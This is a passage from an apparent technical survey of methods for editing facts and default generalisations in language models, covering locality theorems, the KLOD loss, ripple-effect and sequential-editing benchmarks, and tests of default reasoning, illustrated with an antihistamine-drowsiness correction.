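A theorem in Guo's thesis seems to set a hard limit on all of these methods. It starts from superposition, the hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions. If n features share d dimensions and α = n/d is above 1, their keys can't all be perpendicular. The theorem assumes that each key has length about 1, that any two keys overlap by at most c/√d, and that the squares of one key's overlaps with all the others add up to at most c²α.

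"Perfect generalisation" here means that the edited key produces exactly the new value, and "perfect locality" means that no other key's value moves. The theorem states that an edit with perfect generalisation shifts the other values by an average of at least

*(c/√d)(1 − 1/α) × (size of the edit)*.

The proof begins with the smallest exact update, which shifts every other value in proportion to its key's overlap with the target. A second update could cancel some of these shifts, but it must not change the target's value, which restricts it to d − 1 dimensions. It therefore cannot cancel all n − 1 shifts, and a fraction of about 1 − 1/α of the other values remain shifted.

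Guo turns this into a budget for the number of edits. If each edit has size η and the model can tolerate a total shift of τ, the budget is

*K\* = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α))*.

For Llama 2 7B, Guo uses d = 4,096, α = 2.1, c = 1.10, η = 0.87 and τ = 0.1, which gives a limit of about 13 edits. Each edit shifts a typical other value by about 0.8%, so about 13 edits reach the 10% tolerance.

The theorem doesn't follow from its stated assumptions, because they limit how much keys can overlap, while a guarantee of damage requires a minimum overlap. For example, in 4,097 dimensions, the target key can have an axis of its own while the other 4,096 dimensions hold two sets of 4,096 perpendicular keys, arranged so that each key in one set overlaps by 1/64 with each key in the other. All the assumptions hold, with α close to 2, but an edit along the target's axis changes nothing else. The proof avoids such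 cases by treating the keys as random, so its conclusion applies only to typical arrangements of keys.

The budget also adds the shifts as if they all pointed the same way. If edits are independent, as in the proof, their shifts partly cancel and the total grows with the square root of the number of edits. The same figures then allow about 160 edits instead of 13.

Guo's experimental results for ROME fit the smaller number. On Llama 2 7B, retention of 5,000 trivia facts was 90.8% after 10 edits and 84.1% after 15. The results for MEMIT fit less well, because Guo predicted a budget of 38 edits across three layers, but retention had already fallen to 83.7% after 25.

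Other results show that 13 is not a general ceiling. When Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once, accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. This is consistent with the theorem, because Guo allows larger budgets for updates of higher rank, and a batch of 10,000 edits has a very high rank. A question-answering score can miss small shifts in a model's values, since a value can move by 1% without changing any answer, but that is a reason to doubt how much those shifts matter.

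The two-dimensional example still shows that if the protected keys span the space, even a single edit to that matrix alters the output for at least one of them. The damage depends on how the keys overlap and how far the outputs can shift before the model's answers change. This limit applies only to updates that act on every input in the same way, and some methods avoid it by applying the correction only to selected inputs.

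### Learned editors and external memories

A learned editor is a second network that produces the edit. With MEND, one of the earliest, a developer supplies the corrected fact and computes the ordinary fine-tuning gradient. The editor then converts that gradient into a change to the model's weights. Any protection for other beliefs comes from the editor's training, which rewards edits that work and penalises changes to the model's outputs on unrelated examples. This protection therefore depends on how closely a new correction resembles the training examples.

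These editors have done badly on long sequences of edits. In Meng and colleagues' test of 10,000 facts, GPT-J answered 26.4% of the questions correctly before editing and 19.4% after MEND edited it. In Liu, Liu and Li's test of Llama 3, RLEdit, a newer editor trained with reinforcement learning, succeeded on 80% of the edits when there were 300 and on none when there were 5,000.

External memories leave the weights alone. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, present one called LightEdit, which works as follows:

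1. The developer stores the correction as a sentence, such as "Antihistamines typically do not cause drowsiness".
2. When a question arrives, a search program retrieves the stored sentences most similar to it.
3. A small classifier judges whether each sentence is relevant to the question.
4. If none is, the unedited model answers as usual.
5. If any are, the system adds them to the prompt and lowers the probability that the answer starts with the first token of the old answer.

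With step 4, questions that the classifier judges irrelevant get exactly the old answers, which no change to the weights can offer. In tests on false facts, LightEdit kept 97.8% of unrelated answers and gave the new answer 99.7% of the time, though only 81.4% of the time when the question was reworded. GRACE, an older memory that compares hidden states instead of sentences, gave the new answer only 6.5% of the time. It scored perfectly on locality by keeping every unrelated answer, as would any memory that almost never applies its corrections.

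The classifier also determines which questions the correction affects. It must mark the stored sentence as relevant to "Can I drive after taking my hay fever tablet?", even though that question mentions neither antihistamines nor drowsiness. A correct relevance judgement can still make the answer worse. If someone asks how they will feel after taking an antihistamine with a sedative, the stored sentence is relevant, but step 5 then makes "drowsy" less likely when it is probably still the correct answer.

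*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal features to determine whether an edit applies to a prompt. It relies on a transcoder, an added network that represents an MLP's activity as a small number of active features, each ideally standing for one concept. SCAN finds the features that contributed most to the old answer and stores altered versions of them. For a new prompt, it divides the number of features the prompt shares with the stored set by the number that appear in either. If the result is high enough, SCAN adds the change to the hidden state. It kept general exam performance intact after 3,000 edits, while the other methods tested deteriorated. But a prompt about antihistamines and hay fever may well share many features with the drowsiness edit, so the beliefs most at risk are again those about the same subject.

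### Keeping the other answers in proportion

KLOD returns to fine-tuning and changes the loss. For each token of the target answer, it does two things that ordinary cross-entropy doesn't.

First, KLOD stops raising the target's probability p once it reaches a chosen threshold, which Jeong, Kim and Kang set at 0.85. It penalises the model only while the target's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are below those of the threshold.

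Second, it preserves the relative probabilities of all the other tokens. It leaves out the target, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and penalises any difference from the same distribution in the original model. Suppose the model originally completes "Antihistamines typically make people feel" with these probabilities, and training raises "alert" to 0.85:

| Next word | Before | After, with proportions kept |
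|---|---|---|
| sleepy | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| better | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| sick | 0.10 | 0.017 |
| alert | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Ordinary cross-entropy would be just as low if the remaining 0.15 all went to "purple". KLOD would penalise that heavily.

A third term covers the rest of the training text. At every position before the answer, the model should predict the next token exactly as it did originally. The full loss is

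*L = L(target) + 0.6 L(other tokens) + 1.2 L(earlier positions)*,

where the last two terms use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training changes one matrix in one layer.

Jeong and colleagues tested the loss on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 false facts. The first row of the next table shows ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix. All figures are percentages.

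| Loss | New answer given | New answer given to a paraphrase | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.77 | 55.83 | 1.87 |
| Threshold only | 99.72 | 61.73 | 2.02 |
| Threshold and earlier positions | 99.70 | 52.70 | 9.15 |
| Threshold and other tokens | 99.60 | 52.05 | 41.30 |
| All three (KLOD) | 99.70 | 47.37 | 44.75 |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model almost every new answer, but the model lost nearly all the unrelated ones. Stopping training early made little difference. Most of the improvement came from preserving the other tokens' relative probabilities, and excluding the target token from that comparison also helped. When the penalty covered all tokens, including the target, and nothing protected the earlier positions, only 32.90% of unrelated answers were preserved.

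However, KLOD's new answers carried over to paraphrases less often. Raising the threshold to almost 1 increased success on paraphrases to 62.35% but reduced the share of unrelated answers kept to 19.48%. That is still a better combination than cross-entropy achieved. On Qwen2.5 7B, KLOD did better than cross-entropy on both measures, though it kept only 29.45% of unrelated answers. It kept far more on ZsRE, a set of ordinary factual questions, where Llama 3 kept 86.47% after 3,000 edits and around 60% after 150,000, about twice as many as with cross-entropy.

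These results are a little surprising, because KLOD uses no unrelated text during training. Both of its protective terms apply only to the sentences that contain the corrections. Keeping the model's predictions steady on those sentences evidently limits the damage elsewhere, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular belief, such as the one about sedatives, will stay the same.

KLOD's rule resembles conditional preservation, which keeps the relative odds of situations that relate to the new default in the same way. But KLOD puts every token except the target in a single group, so in the example "sleepy" stays three times as likely as "better". Conditional preservation would put these two words in different groups, because a sleepy patient is an exception to the corrected default and a patient who feels better need not be.

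## What happens to a model's other beliefs after a factual edit?

The locality figures in the last section depend on how testers decide whether an unrelated answer has survived the edit. Researchers mostly use three scores. Liu and colleagues illustrate them with the belief that a man called Mike works at the Illinois Institute of Technology, tested after an edit that moves someone else to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

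- **Exact match:** the model must answer "Where does Mike work?" with exactly "Illinois Institute of Technology".
- **Token accuracy:** the tester feeds in the correct answer one token at a time and counts how often the model's top prediction for the next token is right.
- **Answer comparison:** the model must find "Illinois Institute of Technology" more probable than "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

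All three compare the edited model with an answer key, not with what the model believed before the edit. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues put 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama 3 8B. A second model judged that only about 33% of its answers agreed with the key. Even among those, only 0.5% matched the key exactly, because "MIT" counts as wrong when the key has the full name. Token accuracy was 40.6% where the model agreed with the key and 37.6% where it didn't, so it hardly measures knowledge. A model given "Massachusetts" by the tester can guess "Institute of Technology" whoever the question is about.

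The answer comparison is too lenient. On CounterFact, a set of deliberately false edits, the unedited model passed 81.2% of the comparisons even on questions where its own answer didn't match the answer key. An edited model could also start answering that Mike works in Ohio and still pass, as long as it ranked Illinois above Massachusetts.

### Comparing the model with itself

Liu and colleagues propose dropping the answer key. The tester puts an unrelated question to the model before and after the edit and compares the two next-token distributions at the end of the question. One measure is the KL divergence between them. Another is the overlap between the *k* most probable tokens before and after:

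*overlap = |S(before) ∩ S(after)| / k*.

If four of the top five tokens are the same, the overlap is 80%.

One test of whether these measures respond to real differences used a 10,000-fold range of weights for MEMIT's protection of other keys. Stronger protection should improve locality. On CounterFact, the answer comparison stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while the share of questions with the same top token ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%.

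The methods also rank differently under the new measures. The next table gives results for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 ZsRE edits made in one batch. PMET is a variant of MEMIT that computes its target values differently. All three methods scored above 90% on the edits themselves.

| Model | Exact match (%) | Token accuracy (%) | Same top token as before (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.2 | 38.6 | 100 |
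| MEMIT | 5.1 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 6.8 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| PMET | 9.9 | 47.8 | 13.1 |

On the old scores, every edited model preserves knowledge better than the unedited one, which makes no sense. PMET scores best on them but worst of the three methods on the new measure. AlphaEdit also does worse than MEMIT on the new measure, even though its null-space projection is meant to protect other knowledge. Across ten methods, the rankings on the two datasets are almost unrelated under the old scores (an average rank correlation of 0.10) but largely agree under the new measures (0.82).

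A different top token doesn't necessarily mean a different belief. Exact match rose on these unrelated questions even though nobody taught the edited models the answers. The 2,000 short question-and-answer edits probably taught the models to reply with just a name, as the answer key does, instead of beginning a sentence. That would change the first token of many replies without changing what the model believes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only at the end of the question and miss differences later in the answer. A tester who finds a low overlap should read some of the answers before concluding that the edit has damaged the model's beliefs.

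### An ideal reasoner for comparison

Scores of this kind suit beliefs that ought to stay the same. For beliefs that ought to change, a tester needs to know what the new answer should be. Hase and colleagues obtained one in 2024 by building a small artificial world:

1. They took people, places and other entities from the database Wikidata and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about them, covering 100,000 facts. Some facts depended on others. For example, where someone studied made certain occupations more likely.
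2. They trained a language model with 83 million parameters on these sentences until it had memorised more than 90% of the facts.
3. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, to serve as the ideal reasoner.
4. They edited one fact in the language model with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, and gave the Bayesian model the same fact as a batch of new observations.
5. They compared the two models' answers, using 5,000 test cases in all.

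The Bayesian model works by counting. It starts with one imaginary observation of every possible answer and adds one each time the corpus states that answer. For a fact that depends on another, such as occupation, it averages over the possibilities:

*p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school | person)*,

where the sum runs over schools. Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that a woman attended school X and leaves 5% for school Y. If 60% of X's graduates are politicians and 10% of Y's are, the probability that she is a politician should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%.

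The table shows how often the language model agreed with the ideal reasoner when an edit should have changed the answer to the dependent question.

| Question | Before the edit (%) | After the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact (her school) | 90 | 100 |
| The dependent fact (her occupation) | 97 | 1 |
| Another person's school | 91 | 90 |
| Another person's occupation | 98 | 98 |

The edits changed the targeted facts without changing the model's beliefs about other people, but the model almost never updated the beliefs that should have followed from the new facts. A model that kept its old answer about the woman's occupation would have scored about the same. The edits didn't even carry over to a restatement of the new fact. In one example, the model learned that Grace Stone Coates studied at San Salvador University but did not come to believe the sentence "Grace Stone Coates educated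 at San Salvador University is true".

The 1% partly reflects how strict this ideal is. The Bayesian model predicts a person's occupation from their school alone, and uses sentences about occupations only to learn what graduates of each school tend to do. That is correct in the artificial world, where the school determines the odds of every occupation the corpus mentions. But in real life, someone who has read many times that Coates was a Hollywood producer shouldn't conclude that she was a politician after learning that she went to a different university. The language model was also small, and its probabilities for "A", "not A" and "A or B" were inconsistent before any edit. The experiment is still strong evidence that changing one stored answer doesn't by itself change the answers that depend on it.

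### Preserved or merely unchanged?

A locality test that included Coates's occupation would have counted it as preserved. As with GRACE in the last section, a high locality score can mean that the edits did little. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on CounterFact, WISE, which also adds a memory, left the top token unchanged for 97.7% of unrelated questions, but only 18.0% of its edits worked.

A belief that stays the same after the correction is rightly preserved if the model still has grounds for it. Otherwise, the model has failed to update it. We can distinguish these cases with the test from the section on lexicographic revision, in which we ask the model before the edit what a non-sedating antihistamine would do.

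| Belief | Would it hold of a non-sedating antihistamine? (asked before) | After the edit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines relieve hay fever | Yes | Still held | Rightly preserved |
| Antihistamines relieve hay fever | Yes | Dropped | Damaged |
| An antihistamine at bedtime helps people sleep | No | Still held | Failed to update |
| An antihistamine at bedtime helps people sleep | No | Dropped | Rightly changed |

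The test result depends on the model's own earlier beliefs, so the tester needs no answer key. However, the model must be able to answer hypothetical questions sensibly, and one as incoherent as the model Hase and colleagues trained would not give usable answers.

Even a belief in the first row may have survived only because the edit changed the model's response to just one sentence. A tester can rule this out by checking that the beliefs in the lower half of the table changed. If they didn't, the surviving hay fever belief is not evidence that the edit was precise.

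### Why the right answer is often unclear

Outside an artificial world, people often can't say which of a model's other beliefs should change after a factual edit. Hase and colleagues list 12 open problems with model editing, and several concern this question.

One problem is that of background beliefs, described in the first section. Hase and colleagues illustrate it with the philosopher Carl Hempel's raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple seems to be evidence about ravens. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects remain unseen. If the apple was the last one and every raven so far was black, then all ravens are black, but if billions of objects remain, the apple is almost no evidence. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had checked a model's background beliefs before judging its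 conclusions.

A correction can also be consistent with many possible worlds. If Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, both could be Italian or both could be French. This problem is common because denying a claim rarely establishes what is true instead. An edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, for example, doesn't specify where he or she lives now. "Antihistamines typically do not cause drowsiness" is easier because the obvious alternative is that people stay alert. But it still leaves open why people believed otherwise, and whether the studies that reported drowsiness were wrong about other effects too.

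Missing context makes this worse. A typical edit consists of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in", and a new answer, "London", with no source or evidence. It doesn't specify whether someone moved the tower or everyone had been mistaken about its location. A developer could include the reason for the antihistamine correction in the training text.

Hase and colleagues also point out that almost all tests replace a true belief with a false one, as the Space Needle edit does. This makes the consequences harder to work out, because they can't be checked against the real world. In earlier work, Hase and others had found it easier to insert falsehoods than to correct a model's mistakes, so success rates on false edits may overstate how well real corrections work.

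### Ripple effects

Tests of ripple effects avoid some of these difficulties by using consequences that follow from simple rules. If the president of the United States changes, so does the first lady, but the capital stays the same. The best-known test set, RippleEdits, contains 5,000 edits and six types of question. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), models edited by changing their weights originally answered fewer than half of these questions correctly. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

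*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on GPT-J. For each edit, the tests covered facts that should change with it and facts about the same subject that should not. Averaged over five editing methods, 62.5% of the first group changed correctly, but 64.7% of the second group went from right to wrong. The second figure understates how much correct knowledge the model lost, because it is a percentage of all the facts in the group, including any the model had wrong before the edit.

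These edits do spread, but with little distinction between facts that should change and facts that shouldn't. Four of the five methods had a higher rate of damage than of correct change, and AlphaEdit had the highest damage rate, 71.2%. The exception, GLAME, uses a graph of related facts to plan each edit, and it had a damage rate of 54.5%. Hase and colleagues saw almost no damage because the facts they expected to stay the same were about other people. The hay fever belief is more vulnerable because it has the same subject as the correction.

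Damage was more common when the edited and protected facts had similar internal keys, as the formulas in the last section predict. Correct changes were most common at moderate similarity. When two keys are very close but the facts need different new answers, it is hard to produce both with one update. Huang and colleagues present these patterns as correlations. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) also reports correlations, using the overlap between facts' internal representations to predict which ones an edit will disturb. Its predictions matched the observed damage much better than older gradient-based predictions did. A developer could use such a tool to choose which beliefs to test after an edit.

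Huang and colleagues' method, JNO, sets the new values for an edit and its consequences together and limits changes that would affect protected facts. They compared it with older methods on 839 RippleEdits requests. The table gives the scores for Llama 3 8B, in percent.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit itself | 96.3 | 95.2 | 99.2 | 96.2 |
| Facts the edit implies | 53.8 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 72.1 |
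| Two-step reasoning from the edit | 37.3 | 38.9 | 43.2 | 58.2 |
| The subject under another name | 58.2 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 73.3 |
| Facts about independent relations kept | 36.1 | 43.5 | 55.7 | 72.4 |
| Other valid answers kept | 36.1 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 63.8 |

The last row concerns questions with several correct answers, such as a person's siblings, where adding one answer shouldn't remove the others. Huang and colleagues helped all four methods in this comparison by giving each one related facts to edit along with the main one. Even so, the older methods did far better on the edit itself than on anything connected with it.

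JNO improved both change and preservation, which suggests that a developer need not trade one for the other. The two also depend mostly on different parts of the method. Removing the penalty that limits spillover lowered the two preservation scores by 16 and 19 points and the three consequence scores by less than two. Removing the part that coordinates the new values lowered the consequence scores by about 11 points each and the preservation scores by about four or five. But JNO requires the neighbouring facts in advance. When Huang and colleagues replaced 30% of them with facts from other edits, the score for independent relations dropped from 72.4% to 63.9%.

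Ripple scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that the original protocol counts the consequences only of edits that pass an initial check. A method that fails on difficult edits may therefore not be scored on their consequences. Huang and colleagues avoid this by scoring every edit request.

### Damage to beliefs that share an answer

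An edit can also disturb beliefs about other subjects that have the same answer. For example, the antihistamine and sedative defaults both have the answer "drowsiness". Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, although their edits stop a model from reciting memorised passages and don't change facts. Each edit makes particular tokens less likely at chosen points in a passage. As a check, they collected other contexts in which the model had correctly predicted the same tokens.

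The edits spoiled 19.3% of these predictions in the model OLMo-7B when they used at most five small weight updates per passage, and 53.3% when they used up to 20. The damage barely showed on general benchmarks. In the five-update version, scores on common-sense, science and factual questions changed by less than 0.4 percentage points. A developer who checked the antihistamine correction only on benchmarks like these could easily miss that the model no longer predicts drowsiness from sedatives.

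### Many edits in sequence

Developers usually need to correct a model more than once, and older methods eventually ruin it with repeated use. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, edited Llama 3 8B one fact at a time. Performance collapsed after about 400 edits with MEMIT and 4,000 with AlphaEdit. Scores on general language tasks typically fell to near zero within the first 4,000 edits.

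They trace the collapse to a feedback loop in the size of the edited weights. In the simplest case, an edit replaces the matrix's output for one key *k* and leaves its output for every perpendicular direction alone. The squared size of the matrix then changes by

*‖Wₙ‖² − ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² = (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²*,

where *v_old* and *v_new* are the outputs for that key before and after the *n*th edit. In their measurements, both outputs got longer as the matrix grew, and the new one grew faster. Each edit therefore enlarges the matrix by a roughly constant percentage, and the growth is exponential. At 1% per edit, 400 edits would multiply the squared size by more than 50.

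Their remedy is to rescale every new output to a fixed length, measured on the unedited model. This delayed MEMIT's collapse to about 1,500 edits and AlphaEdit's to beyond 21,000, without making individual edits noticeably less effective. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) gives a related explanation, that repeated edits distort the directions in which a weight matrix has its strongest effect, and that the model's general abilities depend on those directions.

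A collapsed model can still get scores that look respectable. After all 20,877 CounterFact edits, Llama 3 edited with MEMIT gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 50.95% of the edited questions, and the old answer a higher probability on 49.05% of neighbouring questions. The second figure is the locality score. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model's choice between the answers did not depend on the question. A locality score near 50% therefore means that none of the knowledge this test measures is left. With the new remedy, 98.0% of edits succeeded, but locality fell from 89.8% before editing to 60.4%, losing about three-quarters of its original margin over chance.

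*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some newer editors, including RLEdit and UltraEdit, remain effective over 20,000 edits. These editors adjust each gradient using a running average and spread of all the gradients so far. When Ma and colleagues removed this step, performance collapsed. With it, earlier edits made later ones work better by improving the running estimates. The way edits are applied also matters. Ma and colleagues applied theirs in batches of 100. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues applied CounterFact edits one at a time, only 60% of UltraEdit's and 65% of RLEdit's had succeeded by the end, and locality for both was below 50%.

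Other recent methods also preserve general abilities through more edits. After 10,000 edits, the model in *HiEdit* (2026) performed about as well as the unedited model on most general tests, and it still did well after 20,000. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) also tests mathematics and coding, and reports that its method held up better over 10,000 edits than ROME, MEMIT or fine-tuning.

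A method that preserves a model's general abilities through short factual edits may not do so through longer corrections. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) introduced MOSE, which preserved these abilities through long runs of short factual edits. But when *ManiEdit* (2026) tested free-text edits on Qwen2.5 7B, the model edited with MOSE had clearly deteriorated after 200 edits and scored near zero on general tasks after 500. With two other methods, scores fell to near zero within 100 edits. ManiEdit's own method kept scores within one or two points of the original model's throughout. The free-text results are more relevant to correcting a default, because such a correction is likely to need an explanation and some exceptions.

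The order of edits can matter as much as their number. Hakimi and colleagues applied the same 100 edits to OLMo-7B in three different orders and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity started at 16.6. With the five-update version of their method, it rose by 1.5 in the best order and by 107.7 in the worst. REVS, an older method, raised it by between 1.2 and 2.6 depending on the order, but left far more of the targeted passages recoverable. These edits fall short of Parikh's relevance axiom, under which the order of unrelated corrections makes no difference. A developer with several corrections to make should try more than one order and test the model's other beliefs after each.

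## Can a generalisation be edited like a single fact?

The edits in the last section concerned single people and places. A default generalisation covers a whole class, so correcting it should change what the model predicts about most members and leave the exceptions alone. That can only work if the model already infers the properties of members from those of their class.

### Do models reason with defaults?

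Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. A typical question was whether "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog" make it reasonable to infer that David has a tail. Each pattern had 20 examples, plus 20 more about made-up kinds such as "zarpies", so that models couldn't rely on facts about real animals. Several patterns match requirements from earlier sections.

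| Pattern | Example | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | Birds fly, so white birds fly | Rational monotony |
| Irrelevant fact | Birds fly, and Tweety is a bird and a sparrow, so Tweety flies | Rational monotony |
| Transitivity | Sparrows are birds and birds fly, so sparrows fly | Inheritance by subclasses |
| Penguin principle | Birds fly but penguins don't, so Tweety the penguin doesn't fly | Exceptions |
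| Independence | Dogs are hairy and have four legs, so a three-legged dog is hairy | Other defaults about the same class |

The strengthening pattern only partly tests rational monotony, which allows the inference from birds to white birds unless the reasoner believes that birds are normally not white. Most birds aren't white, so a model that doesn't make this inference might not be violating rational monotony.

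On the 15 patterns that experts find uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and GPT-4 scored 93.5%, while guessing would score 50%. Ten of the 28 models scored below 60%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the high scores matter more than the low ones. Results for real and made-up kinds were closely correlated (0.95), which suggests the models were responding to the form of the inference.

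Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy. Among models that had scored above 75%, the average drop was 11 percentage points, although one version of GPT-4o gained 17. In the wrong answers that Kirkpatrick and Sterken read, models treated a single exception as refuting a default, required deductive certainty, or rejected a default because too few members fitted it.

The models were much worse at recognising that a default allows exceptions. "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" make it reasonable to expect that Chuck is cute, but the conclusion doesn't follow deductively, because Chuck may be an exception. For this pattern, the 28 models accepted the reasonable inference 80.5% of the time but correctly denied that it was deductive only 25.1% of the time. A habit of answering "yes" may explain some of this. But the models could handle an exception when the question stated it.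 When told that a particular bird didn't fly, 87% of the time they declined to conclude that it did.

A model that treated the corrected antihistamine default as a universal rule would wrongly predict that diphenhydramine leaves people alert, as lexicographic revision does. Writing "typically" into the correction might reduce this risk, but Kirkpatrick and Sterken used bare sentences like "cats are cute", so we can't tell from their results by how much.

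### Changing an answer when an exception turns up

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested nine models over whole conversations. Their program generates classes and properties, links them with defaults, and reveals one new fact per turn. After each fact, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" when asked whether a certain conclusion holds. The program computes the right answer by letting information about a narrower class override information about a wider one.

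Some conversations involve a tree of classes, where a property can fail for one subclass and still hold for its siblings. A model that handles these conversations correctly should be able to treat diphenhydramine as an exception without changing its answers about other antihistamines. GPT-5.1 answered 93 to 97% of the easy inheritance questions correctly and 70 to 80% of the hard ones. It did worse on long chains of defaults, answering 64% correctly in easy conversations and 55% in hard ones.

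Sadhu and colleagues also looked for confirmation bias. They took the turns where a model had just answered "yes" and compared its accuracy after a supporting fact with its accuracy after a defeating one. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Model | Chains of defaults | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3 32B, with extended thinking | 1 | 7 |
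| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |

After a defeating fact in a chain of defaults, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer only 3.5% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues interpret such results as resistance to contrary evidence, but "unknown" also counts as wrong where the program's answer is "no". GPT-5-mini answered only 20.3% of these turns correctly, yet when the right answer changed during a line of questioning, it kept its first answer only 2% of the time. It seems to have stopped answering "yes" without switching to "no". That may be reasonable, since losing the grounds for a belief isn't always a reason to deny it. Qwen3 without extended thinking looks more resistant to contrary evidence, because it kept its first answer 48% of the time when the right answer changed.

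Extended thinking almost removed Qwen3's bias, whereas step-by-step prompting worsened the performance of many of the older models. However, the tasks were different. A long chain of defaults has intermediate steps to reason through, but in a one-step inference, extra reasoning mostly creates opportunities to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Irrelevant facts also affected some models more than others. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of the updates about unrelated branches of the tree, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B did so less than 1% of the time. Gemma 4 31B's answers also depended on the order of the questions. It recognised 97% of the time that a defeating fact weakened the conclusion when it answered the main question first, but only 26% of the time when the order was reversed. Someone testing an edited model should therefore ask each question in a fresh conversation,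 because earlier answers may affect later ones.

In both studies, the defaults were in the prompt. The results suggest that a capable model can use a default given to it in the prompt, but they don't show whether editing the weights can give it one.

### Moving a member to another class

Work on editing generalisations began with judgements of plausibility. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) adapted MEMIT to correct such judgements in GPT-2 models, and tested the edits on paraphrases, neighbouring statements and questions that required reasoning. It noted that common sense is harder to edit than encyclopedic fact because a question may have many good answers; an apple, for example, can be green, red or yellow. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) turned to longer answers and used GPT-4 to judge how closely the edited model's text matched the target.

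In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) tested inheritance more directly by moving things from one category to another. If an edit makes a cobra a kind of dog, the model should output that a cobra barks. Properties that the old and new categories share should stay the same. The benchmark has 976 such edits, covering animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments. The editing method is given only the new category, not its properties. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, in percent, on multiple-choice questions where guessing would score about 25%.

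| Method | New category given | Properties that should change | Properties that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 14 | 78 |
| Fine-tuning | 98 | 23 | 73 |
| ROME | 78 | 43 | 76 |
| New category stated in the prompt | 100 | 47 | 91 |
| People | not tested | 86 | 91 |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new category almost perfectly, but the model's answers about the changed properties were no better than guesses. ROME did better on these properties, but only half as well as the 19 people who took the test. On properties that should have stayed the same, ROME scored slightly lower than the unedited model.

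*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design to study how an edit affects higher levels of a hierarchy. It edits a model's internal representation of Tokyo so that the model places the city in France, then asks for the city's region and continent. The answers should change to Western Europe and Europe. If the edit places Tokyo in China instead, the answers should remain Eastern Asia and Asia. Pairing the two cases helps distinguish an edit that follows the hierarchy from one that simply disturbs every answer about Tokyo.

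These experiments reassign a member to a class whose properties the model already knows. The antihistamine correction instead has to change the class's typical property while keeping its members the same.

### Rewriting the definition of a class

Wang, Mao and colleagues came closer in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) by editing classes themselves. Their benchmark, ConceptEdit, replaces the definitions of 452 concepts with those of other concepts, then tests whether the model still counts known instances as members. For example, if "publisher" is redefined as "very tall building", Victoria University Press should no longer count as a publisher.

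A model can reproduce a new definition of a category and still classify things by the old one. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B reproduced the new definitions with 100% token accuracy, but its judgements about which instances belonged to each category changed in under 1% of cases. ROME and MEMIT scored a little over 90% on the definitions and changed about a third of the judgements. Putting the new definition in the prompt changed fewer than 4% of them.

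Editing a default, however, should not change which things belong to the category. Diphenhydramine is an antihistamine whether or not antihistamines typically cause drowsiness. If an edit made the model deny this, it would have changed the meaning of "antihistamine" instead of a belief about the drugs, but ConceptEdit would count the change as a success.

### Editing a rule and testing its instances

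More recent benchmarks test whether a model applies an edited general rule to particular cases. *RuleEdit* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the antihistamine example. Its medical part starts from 480 classes of medicine in a US National Library of Medicine catalogue, with about ten drugs for each. After an edit to the model's belief about a class, the benchmark tests the model on individual drugs in that class. Other parts cover laws and historical events.

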